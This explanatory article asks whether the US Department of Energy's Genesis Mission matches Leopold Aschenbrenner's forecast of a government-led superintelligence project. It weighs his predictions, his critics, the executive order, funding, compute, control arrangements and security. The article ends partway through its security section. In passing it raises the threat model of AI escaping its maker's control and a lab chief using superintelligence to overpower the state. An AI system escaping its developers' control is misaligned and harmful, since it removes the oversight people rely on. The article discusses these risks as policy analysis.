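# Is the Genesis Mission the government AGI project that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted?

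## What did Aschenbrenner predict the government would do?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States government would be leading an effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans in nearly every field. He called this effort the Project. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The order compared the programme to the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison for the Project.

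Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, on a team that studied how to control AI far smarter than people. The company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's defences against foreign spies inadequate, but OpenAI denies that the memo led to his firing, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*.

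Aschenbrenner expected the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2027. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. This "intelligence explosion" would produce superintelligence. The lab would hold the resulting model as a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied that file would have the model, and much of the case for government control rests on that risk.

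### The forecast and its dates

Aschenbrenner made his predictions about the government in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the series. He predicted that around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would turn sombre and officials would begin to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project would be under way by "late 26/27/28", followed by an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. He expected the government to act late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb, and probably after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do. He compared the sudden change to the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed Covid and then, within weeks, the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

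Aschenbrenner's window for the project to start runs to the end of 2028. As of December 2026 it has barely opened, so his dates cannot yet have failed. But the timing has become tighter, because in the investor letter that Dina describes, dated 24 November 2026, he expects full superintelligence in 2028. If he is right, a government that waits until late in the window will start after the superintelligence it was supposed to manage has arrived.

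He did not write a checklist, but the chapter contains six claims definite enough to hold against events:

1. **The aim is superintelligence.** The programme exists to build AGI and go on from there, with national defence as the first use.
2. **The state is at the helm.** The government holds the chain of command, whatever the legal form.
3. **The leading labs merge.** They do so "voluntarily", a word that Aschenbrenner keeps in quotation marks.
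4. **Congress appropriates trillions** of dollars for chips and electric power.
5. **A core team moves to a secure site.** A few hundred researchers work under guard, perhaps in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a secured room or building for handling secret intelligence.
6. **A coalition of democracies forms.** Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies join, somewhat as Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic research.

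News reports would be enough to check most of these six predictions. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, would be hard to hide. The predicted spending of trillions of dollars is probably the least useful sign of whether such a project exists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that a national project could bring a training run once expected at the end of the decade forward to the end of 2027. Its yearly cost, as a share of GDP, would be below NASA's during the Apollo programme. On those figures, the government could run a serious project for less than Aschenbrenner expected, so if Congress didn't appropriate trillions, that would count more against his cost estimate than against his forecast of a government project.

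### How much room he left himself

Aschenbrenner did not insist on nationalisation. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that lab researchers might end up employed by the military, but he expected "a more suave orchestration". The Pentagon might work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the big cloud companies, the labs and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts. In a footnote, he conceded that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since the companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to hold a finished one. Once the danger had passed, he expected the firms to sell civilian superintelligence freely, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

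All this makes the forecast hard to refute. Boeing is a private company with shareholders, rivals and airline customers. If its dealings with the Pentagon are the standard, a handful of large defence contracts with frontier labs might count as The Project, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon signing none if AI becomes powerful. The comparison also fits poorly with the third test, because Boeing and Lockheed Martin bid against each other and nobody has merged them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong split the claim in two. The commenter thought it inevitable, and already visible, that the military and the intelligence services would get involved. The second part, that their response would look like nationalisation followed by a Manhattan Project, is the only one at much risk of being wrong, and it seemed to the commenter plausible but "not indisputable".

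The Boeing comparison is still informative. The Pentagon decides what a stealth fighter is for, pays for its development and controls who may buy it. On that reading, the second test requires the government to direct the most advanced AI work and decide who gets the results. Buying access to a chatbot or inspecting models before their release would not be enough. The first two tests are the core of the forecast, because Aschenbrenner states them without qualification. The other four concern the mechanics, where he allows for "a lot of flux." A project that passed only the first two would still bear out most of what he wrote, but failing either would make it a different project from the one he predicted, whatever its budget.

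### Why he thought it would happen

Aschenbrenner bases his prediction on the military power of superintelligence. He expects it to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore expects the US government to put AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons, not the internet. He then gives several reasons why private companies could not remain in charge of it.

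Espionage is the only reason for a government project that Aschenbrenner considers sufficient by itself. Anyone who stole the weights of a superintelligent model would have the superintelligence, so he expected China's intelligence service to make that theft its top priority. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that no private company can hold out against a major state's spies working at full force, and that only the American intelligence agencies could supply the necessary vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centres. He also thought that discovering Chinese spies inside the labs might well finally move Congress to act.

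Aschenbrenner also worries about the chain of command. He argues that a chief executive in sole control of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He compares this to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. He contrasts it with the long-standing checks on state power, such as courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. He says the labs' own special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested, apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

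Aschenbrenner's safety concern is the speed of an intelligence explosion. The people in charge might have to decide within days, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while a rival catches up. He thinks competing companies would be tempted to continue, and ordinary regulation would be too slow to stop them. He acknowledges that a government might not manage this well either, but he thinks leaving it to companies is closer to relying on hope.

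Aschenbrenner's last reason is international. Someone would have to pool the West's chips and scientists, guard data centres against sabotage, and keep hostile states from building their own superintelligences. He imagines a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with other countries giving up their own projects in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits. Only a government can offer or enforce such a bargain.

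These are reasons why the country would need such a project, but they don't show that it will get one, and Aschenbrenner passes over this gap rather quickly. He insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". Yet his evidence for the descriptive claim is thin. He offers two precedents, Covid and the atomic bomb, and his confidence that officials will agree with him once the danger is plain. Governments quite often fail to do what their security specialists consider necessary, and by his own account the government had so far left the labs' secrets badly exposed.

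Aschenbrenner's insistence that The Project is a forecast answers some of his critics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog essay, argues that nationalisation is inconsistent with libertarianism, and imposing a Manhattan Project on a peacetime economy with the ideas of Edmund Burke, both of which Aschenbrenner professes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every technological revolution brings calls for central control. Both objections could be right and The Project could still happen. But Aschenbrenner separates forecast from advocacy less clearly than he claims, since he also calls The Project the only sane option and wants it to start early. His forecast could also help to bring The Project about. Goldman reports that policymakers and security officials passed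 the essays around, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction was that some general would read them and conclude, "This requires action."

### Does a takeover follow from his premises?

Critics in 2024 mostly attacked Aschenbrenner's premises. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models cannot reason, that training data would run short and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts. Part of the evidence was a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Most of these objections are now out of date. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the *New Yorker* writer Stephen Witt on which of the 2024 predictions have come true: spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies targeting AI companies, and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks.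 Kannegieter's other worry has held up better. It was that leaders who believe an existential race will end within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising the labs.

Tabarrok (2024) makes a stronger objection in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. He accepts Aschenbrenner's claims that investment will grow a hundredfold, that this will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military power. But he points out that electricity is also essential to military power, since every tank and missile depends on it, and there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Nor was there one for explosives, steel, computing or the internet. In each case the government remained a customer, and often not the largest one.

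Tabarrok also explains why. Taking over an industry is expensive, and a military can keep its edge by guarding only the last few steps of production. A rival with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government oversees nearly the whole chain. The case for taking over AI therefore depends on how much work lies between a trained model and a military use of it. Tabarrok thinks a lot does, so a model looks more like a raw material than a bomb. He cites Aschenbrenner's own numbers as evidence. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, but it solved between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a product that gave the model tools and a way of working.

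Of the four reasons, Tabarrok's objection is strongest on international stability, because a government can restrict exports and organise suppliers without running a lab. On espionage, it weakens as models improve, because a thief who copies the weights gains more when the model needs less built around it. The SWE-bench figures describe the AI of early 2024, while Aschenbrenner was forecasting agents that could take over a whole job by 2027 or 2028. The objection is weaker still on the chain of command. Governments kept their monopoly on force while private firms made the steel, but no steelmaker could have overpowered the state with its steel alone. Electricity is also a poor comparison on safety, where the main concern is that AI might escape its maker's control.

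Tabarrok's argument only partly addresses Aschenbrenner's position. Tabarrok opposes government control of the entire supply chain, from chips to data centres to research, whereas Aschenbrenner would accept contractors as long as the state commands the frontier work. Tabarrok's post does show that military importance alone does not lead to a takeover, so "inevitable" is too strong. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on officials coming to see frontier models as weapons, and they could continue to see them as supplies.

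### The commission's proposal

Within months, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China, recommended something similar. The top recommendation of the 32 in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved that November, was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes superintelligence.

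The USCC proposed giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest in a priority system based on the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets the president make companies prioritise government orders for national defence.

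The recommendation's aim matches Aschenbrenner's first test. The rest of it is much closer to the government's relationship with Boeing than to Los Alamos, with no merger of labs, secure site or alliance. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, confirmed this in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, as he thought the original Manhattan Project had, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The commission's recommendations are not binding.

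Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, criticized the proposal in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* (2024). He noted that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere in the roughly 800-page report outside the proposal, and he suspected it was meant to test reactions. The report gave no justification for this, its boldest proposal. Yet a DX rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sells and every industrial transformer, though it would not let the government seize property. Ball considered this close to command-and-control power over the industry. Like Tabarrok, he doubted that nuclear weapons were the right comparison, and he asked how sensible a Manhattan Project for computers would have sounded.

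He also doubted that AGI would need data centres costing $100 billion, but spending since then has made that position hard to sustain. His practical questions have held up better. He asked who would lead the effort, whether the labs would have to merge and, if so, whose technical approach they would use. He also asked whether the many foreign researchers at these companies could work on it, and whether the public would ever get to use the result. Aschenbrenner had left much the same questions open, remarking that hardly anyone was working on them.

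## What is the Genesis Mission, and is it trying to build AGI?

The commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which also invoked the Manhattan Project, but its goal is to speed up scientific research. The order created the Genesis Mission, which is meant to give scientists AI models, government data, supercomputers and robotic laboratories in one system. The order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the projects that the Department of Energy has funded so far use AI to study subjects such as fusion reactors and RNA.

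### What the order set up

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. It then establishes the mission as a national effort "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery".

The secretary of energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for the work inside the department. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The order let Wright put a senior appointee in charge of daily operations, and that job went to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who used to run IBM's research division. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) names him as director. The technical director, Brian Spears, and his deputy, Rick Stevens, both come from the national laboratories, according to slides from Lawrence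 Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL 2026). All 17 national laboratories belong to the department, and some design nuclear weapons.

Much of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), a shared system that the secretary must build and run. It has six components:

- computing power from the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, enough to train large models;
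- AI agents and other modelling systems that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate steps of the research;
- predictive models, simulations and design tools;
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field;
- secure access to scientific data from the government, companies and public archives, along with synthetic data from the department's own computers;
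- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing.

The secretary also had to list at least 20 national challenges for the Platform to work on, covering advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The order set five main deadlines for the first nine months.

| Deadline | Task | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges | Probably |
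| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available computers, storage and networks | Unclear |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | Unclear |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear |
| 270 days (21 August) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge | Probably |

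The department published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, according to Zhang (2026), a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics. That was day 80, which is consistent with the department and Kratsios both meeting their deadlines. The department had 60 days to send Kratsios a list, and he then had another 30 days to expand it with other agencies.

The evidence is better that the department met the 270-day deadline. In June the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, announced an experimental flight-test vehicle named Aires Tide. Its engineers had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight test faster and more cheaply than usual, and NNSA (2026) called the vehicle "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". In July, CDO Magazine described the Platform's shared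 software, though partly in the future tense, saying users "will be able to" reach its models and data. The order only required the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so the department probably met the deadline. Neither source shows that many scientists were using the Platform by August.

The three tasks in between were inventories, plans and reviews, which the order did not require the department to publish. *A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets*, by the AI commentator Thompson (2026), lists each task under its due date as though the department had completed it, but the entries only paraphrase what the order required.

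### From data to experiment

The Platform runs on the American Science Cloud, a secure network that links computers and instruments across the national laboratories. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), which helps run the network, researchers can use it to prepare datasets, train models, run simulations at several sites at once and control instruments. CDO Magazine says scientists at partner institutions can log in with their usual accounts. A "Model Access Gateway" then connects them to frontier AI models, which they can combine with the laboratories' data, agents that run simulations, and their own tools.

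An RNA project led by the University of California San Diego, one of 12 larger awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), illustrates how research on such a system might go. RNA molecules carry and regulate genetic instructions, and like proteins, they fold into shapes that affect what they do. Reading an RNA molecule's sequence is fairly easy, but working out its shape is much harder, so AI models have few known shapes to learn from. The San Diego team therefore plans to start by making the database of RNA structures five times larger. Models trained on the larger database should predict shapes from sequences better. Biologists could then use the predictions to engineer hardier crops and useful microbes, which they would still have to grow and test. They could add the test results to the database to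 train the next model.

The template for this is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, which began collecting structures in 1971 with the department's support, and the breakthrough came 50 years later. With Genesis, the department hopes to produce such breakthroughs deliberately, in many fields and much faster.

Some projects have no laboratory stage. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion power-grid scenarios in 24 hours. Engineers can't switch off parts of a working grid to see what happens, so the simulation replaces the experiment. The product is a better plan for where to build.

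### The first year

By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The number of challenges had grown from 26 to 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part. The first large call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable call in the department's history. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) had described the programme as a "whole-of-government initiative" that had expanded beyond the department.

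These figures measure how much research the mission has started. Most of that research is too new to have produced anything, since the first awards came in July 2026. The fact sheet describes both GridFM 2.0 and Prometheus by what they will do. Prometheus is a 32-partner project to apply AI to designing, licensing, building and running nuclear plants.

The department's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The order does not include that figure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the goal "audacious" in *The Genesis Mission*. The goal is also vague, because scientific productivity has no agreed measure. Counting papers, patents or drugs could give quite different answers in 2035.

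Gil presents the mission as infrastructure for scientists. In an anniversary interview reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he describes his vision of an "Internet of Science" and denies that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Gil has been asking Congress for more money for months.

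He had gone further in June, in an interview with Scientific American, *Darío Gil* (Nuwer, 2026). He called AI and quantum computing "the new scientific instruments of our time" and compared them to telescopes and microscopes. But he also spoke of designing systems that can "learn, adapt, reason and experiment, not just calculate". Telescopes and microscopes can't do any of those things, and a machine that did all four well enough would be getting close to AGI.

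### Is it an attempt to build AGI?

The Manhattan Project comparison is probably the main reason anyone would think the Genesis Mission is trying to build AGI. In the order, Trump calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime project, which he credits with laying the foundation for the department and its laboratories. The comparison is therefore about scale and, to some extent, the department's history, and it doesn't imply a single decisive invention. The commission had made the same comparison a year earlier and named AGI as the goal, so the administration had a precedent for naming AGI if that was what it wanted.

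Trump writes in the order that the mission will combine the country's scientists, companies and laboratories to achieve "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The rest of the order is about using AI, but "development" could mean building more powerful AI. However, the phrase comes from the opening statement of purpose, which assigns no tasks. The sections that do assign tasks call for "domain-specific foundation models" and research in the listed fields.

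AI research is not one of those fields, although one of them, semiconductors, is closely related. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that do AI research to lead to superintelligence. A government following that path would make automating AI research its top priority, ahead of critical minerals and geothermal energy.

By mid-November 2025, a week before the order, the web page of the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* described the office's mission as establishing a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". The page named a chief technology officer, Ritankar Das, and three colleagues. It looks unfinished, and its contact details still read "The Office of Placeholder".

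The lab's planned work was fairly modest for its name. The staff would clean and combine data from the 17 national laboratories, and train open-source foundation models in fields where the department had unique data. They would also share data with leading AI companies and look into building a "self-driving" laboratory, in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Most of this reappears in the order, so the plan looks like an early version of Genesis. The name suggests that somebody in the department was happy to use the frontier labs' vocabulary. But the plan was to release the models as open source, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the weights kept secret.

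The mission has kept this preference for openness. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026 and asked researchers and companies for advice on it. The initiative is meant to build open-weight models, which anyone can download. The department probably wouldn't plan to release models this way if it believed it was about to build a decisive weapon.

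Thompson makes the boldest opposing case. He describes Genesis as "a new initiative to train frontier AI models" on the department's data, and maps it onto his checklist of steps towards artificial superintelligence. He estimates the data at about 3.6 exabytes, or 14,000 times what he thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-5. He argues that adding measurements of the physical world on this scale to the text that models already learn from would make it possible to discover things without relying on human text alone.

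That estimate is less reliable than it looks. Thompson converts every petabyte of data into 250 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models learn from, though he acknowledges that scientific data does not divide up as English does. Nearly half of his total also comes from two of the 30 datasets. One is the nuclear weapons archive, most of which is presumably classified. The other is 700 petabytes of logs recording how two supercomputers, Summit and Frontier, moved data in and out of storage. These logs might help someone run a supercomputer, but they seem unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

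Thompson also makes a point about ownership. If the frontier labs trained a future GPT or Claude on government data, the government could attach conditions to its use, and the model would become "a state-anchored asset operated by private labs". This could happen, because the order provides for agreements on sharing data and models with outside partners. Such an arrangement would give officials much more influence if the labs needed the data to build leading models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had frontier models before Genesis existed. A lab that turned down the data would probably have a model that was worse at some sciences, but could otherwise carry on as before.

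For now, the AI companies supply the frontier models in Genesis, and scientists reach them through the Platform's gateway. Livermore's slides describe a system that combines "frontier industry capability" with the department's expertise. This is close to what Tabarrok expected, with the government as a customer.

The goal of doubling scientific productivity in ten years also suggests that officials don't expect anything like Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. It amounts to growth of about 7% a year, and they would surely promise more if they expected one.

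Genesis therefore fails Aschenbrenner's first test, which is that the project aims to build superintelligence. The line between AI for science and AGI isn't entirely clear, because the order also calls for agents that "test new hypotheses" and automate research. An AI system that could do this unaided for all 33 challenges would be hard to tell apart from AGI. Genesis could help create such a system, for instance by giving AI companies data, hard problems and expert feedback. But that would be a by-product, because the programme's stated purpose, tasks and grants are not aimed at building AGI.

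### Why the department now writes "Super Intelligence"

Since the autumn of 2026, the department's announcements have made Genesis sound much more like Aschenbrenner's Project, because the whole government has changed its vocabulary. In October, for example, Gil said that the new awards would help in "turning the promise of Super Intelligence for science" into practical capability.

Trump has long disliked the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces his campaign to rename AI to July 2025, when he complained that it is "not artificial, it's genius". In September 2026 he polled his followers on "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, and three days later he announced at the United Nations that he had chosen "Super". On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of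 Super Intelligence", which directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits.

The term "Super Intelligence" (SI) covers the same technology as "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI, for the purposes of the order, includes everything that already counted as AI under federal law. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines SI just as broadly, as a technology area that includes "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". A spam filter meets that definition, and so does a program that forecasts electricity demand. The same page traces the foundations of SI to research that the department sponsored in the 1960s.

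The switch appears in the mission's own announcements. In July 2026 the department presented its first projects as a way to accelerate "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". In October it added 18 more to the same portfolio to advance "Super Intelligence for Science". One of them, a geothermal project called MAESTRO, will build "an SI platform", according to the department's summary, but the "A" in its name still stands for the "AI" in "Multi-agent AI Expert".

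In Trump's remark that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", which Hendrix also quotes, "Super Intelligence" is likewise his new name for AI in general. Like Aschenbrenner, Trump was talking about a race with other countries, and he went on to say that the United States was ahead of China, but the occasion was a website that answers questions about government information. The renaming can't explain the Scientific Superintelligence Lab's name, however, because the department chose it almost a year earlier.

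The official meaning of SI could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Wiley Rein notes that federal law will cover the same range of technologies unless Congress amends the statutes.

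## How does it compare in money, computing power, control and security?

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for The Project. The administration requested $1.2 billion for the Genesis Mission, and both chambers rejected the request. The mission also has far less computing power than the frontier labs, no authority over what they build, and no role in protecting their model weights. Its best claim to be a successor to the Manhattan Project is institutional, because the department that runs it grew out of that project.

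### Money

A president can set up a programme by executive order, but only Congress can fund it. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025) that such an order creates neither money nor legal authority, so the department had to start with what it already had. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that the order directs the secretary to identify computers for the mission, not to buy new ones.

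A budget law of July 2025 had already given the department $150 million for "transformational artificial intelligence models", to spend by September 2026. The law calls for "self-improving" models. The applications that Sokhansanj and Arnold mention are chip design and new energy technologies, although the term sounds like Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at the national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The call for proposals that drew 5,000 submissions in 2026 offered another $293 million.

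The $1.2 billion request, made in April 2026, would have used unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law to pay for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the mission (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill. It supported the mission but wanted more detail on the costs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft. Wilkinson reports that this draft would limit Genesis to about $467.8 million across three of the department's offices.

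Congress has passed neither version. The department is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Days before the deadline, Senate leaders were preparing a large package to keep the government open into early 2027, while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). The mission may therefore not have a settled budget until next year.

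The two larger figures in the mission's publicity are the more than $5 billion that federal agencies have committed and the $2.5 billion that companies have promised in computing, access to models and other non-cash help. Most of the $5 billion is probably not new money. The White House lists datasets, research facilities and grants among the contributions, and E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the announcement as part of an effort to reshape existing science spending.

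Even the $1.2 billion would have added little to the department's science budget. The request for all the programmes under Darío Gil, the mission's director, was $8.38 billion, $116 million more than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The administration proposed to cut the Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, by $1.1 billion. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget.

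This helps to explain the dispute over whether Genesis takes money from other research. CSIS predicted at the launch that some research programmes would lose funding to the Platform and some scientists would lose computer time. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the mission should not replace the work of other science agencies. Gil denies that his office is diverting research funds. He could be right about the money his office has already spent, but the 2027 request shows that the administration was willing to take money from other research to fund Genesis. So far Congress has refused. The House committee rejected the new office and would raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.525 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27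 Energy and Water Bill Summary*.

All these sums are tiny compared with the forecast. A single trillion dollars is more than 2,000 times the Senate's ceiling of $467.8 million. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* converts to about $100 billion today, or more than 200 times the ceiling. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). At about $600 million a day, it would spend the equivalent of the Senate's ceiling in about 19 hours.

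Adding the $5 billion and the $2.5 billion to the Senate's figure gives a more generous total of about $8 billion. That is 8% of a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and about two weeks of Amazon's spending. This total includes donated services as if they were cash, and commitments that may run for several years as if they were one year's budget.

Judging by these figures, Genesis is not yet paying for anything like a frontier AI project, though a small initial budget doesn't prove that it will stay small. Aschenbrenner points out in *Situational Awareness* that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his atomic research, about $135,000 in today's money, and had to wait months for it.

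### Computing power

The mission's first new supercomputer is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Department of Energy brought it online in less than a year, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department plans a much larger machine, Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips and that Equinox, a smaller machine at Argonne, would have 10,000.

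In 2024 a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would have been among the largest in the world. But in May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips for one OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas. That is about four times as many chips as in the department's largest announced machine, and they are of the same generation. The developers planned for the site to use 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. These figures come from 2025 announcements, and the gap has probably grown, given what the technology companies have spent since.

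The way scientists use the machines matters as much as their size. To train a frontier model, a lab gives most of a very large cluster to one job for weeks or months. Genesis has 297 projects, many of which will need time on the same computers. The department could use those computers to train one large model instead, but it would have to abandon much of the mission.

The companies' donations, which include access to existing models and tokens to run them, don't close this gap. A biologist can use donated tokens to ask a model about RNA, and that can be very useful, but it doesn't give the government the means to build the next model.

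Tech Policy Press reports that Gil has spoken openly about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers. Aschenbrenner had a much larger project in mind. As The New Atlantis summarises his forecast, building enough computing power for AGI would cost about a trillion dollars a year and use at least 20% of the electricity the United States now produces.

### Control

Companies take part in Genesis through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to about 70 in November. The department opened it to universities in July, according to the American Institute of Physics. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the partners the government announced at the launch, though CSIS noted then that nobody had defined their exact roles.

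The order does not oblige any company to join. It requires the secretary of energy to draw up standard agreements for those that do. One kind is the cooperative research and development agreement, a common contract under which a federal laboratory and a company work on a problem together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but it can't pay the company. Other agreements cover the use of data and the sharing of models. The secretary must also decide who will own the resulting inventions, including any from AI-directed experiments, and how to protect trade secrets.

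Companies that want to use government data, models or computers must follow the department's rules on cybersecurity, classification and exports. The order does not extend these rules to models that a company trains for itself, or require a lab to hand over its weights, merge with a rival or ask permission before a training run. OpenAI can give scientists access to a model, as it does with paying customers, without giving them the model itself.

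The consortium superficially resembles the joint venture Aschenbrenner imagined, since it brings together cloud companies, labs and the government. But he expected the venture to be "functionally a project of the national security state", with a single core team of researchers. The consortium's members still compete to build the best AI, and the government doesn't direct that work.

The relationship isn't much like the Pentagon's with Boeing either. The Pentagon pays for the aircraft it orders, whereas the companies in Genesis are contributing services worth more than five times what the Senate committee would let the department spend on the mission. Because the department depends on these contributions, it is in a poor position to tell the companies what to build next. The government is in charge of the Platform and chooses the scientific challenges, but the companies own the most advanced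 AI on the Platform. Genesis therefore fails the second and third tests, state control and a merger of the labs. This conclusion doesn't cover government pressure on the labs outside the mission.

### Security

The order's security rules are strict for a science programme. The Platform must meet the government's standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chain security. The secretary must also set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting" of users. Aschenbrenner's plan was stricter, and the two sets of rules differ mainly in what they protect.

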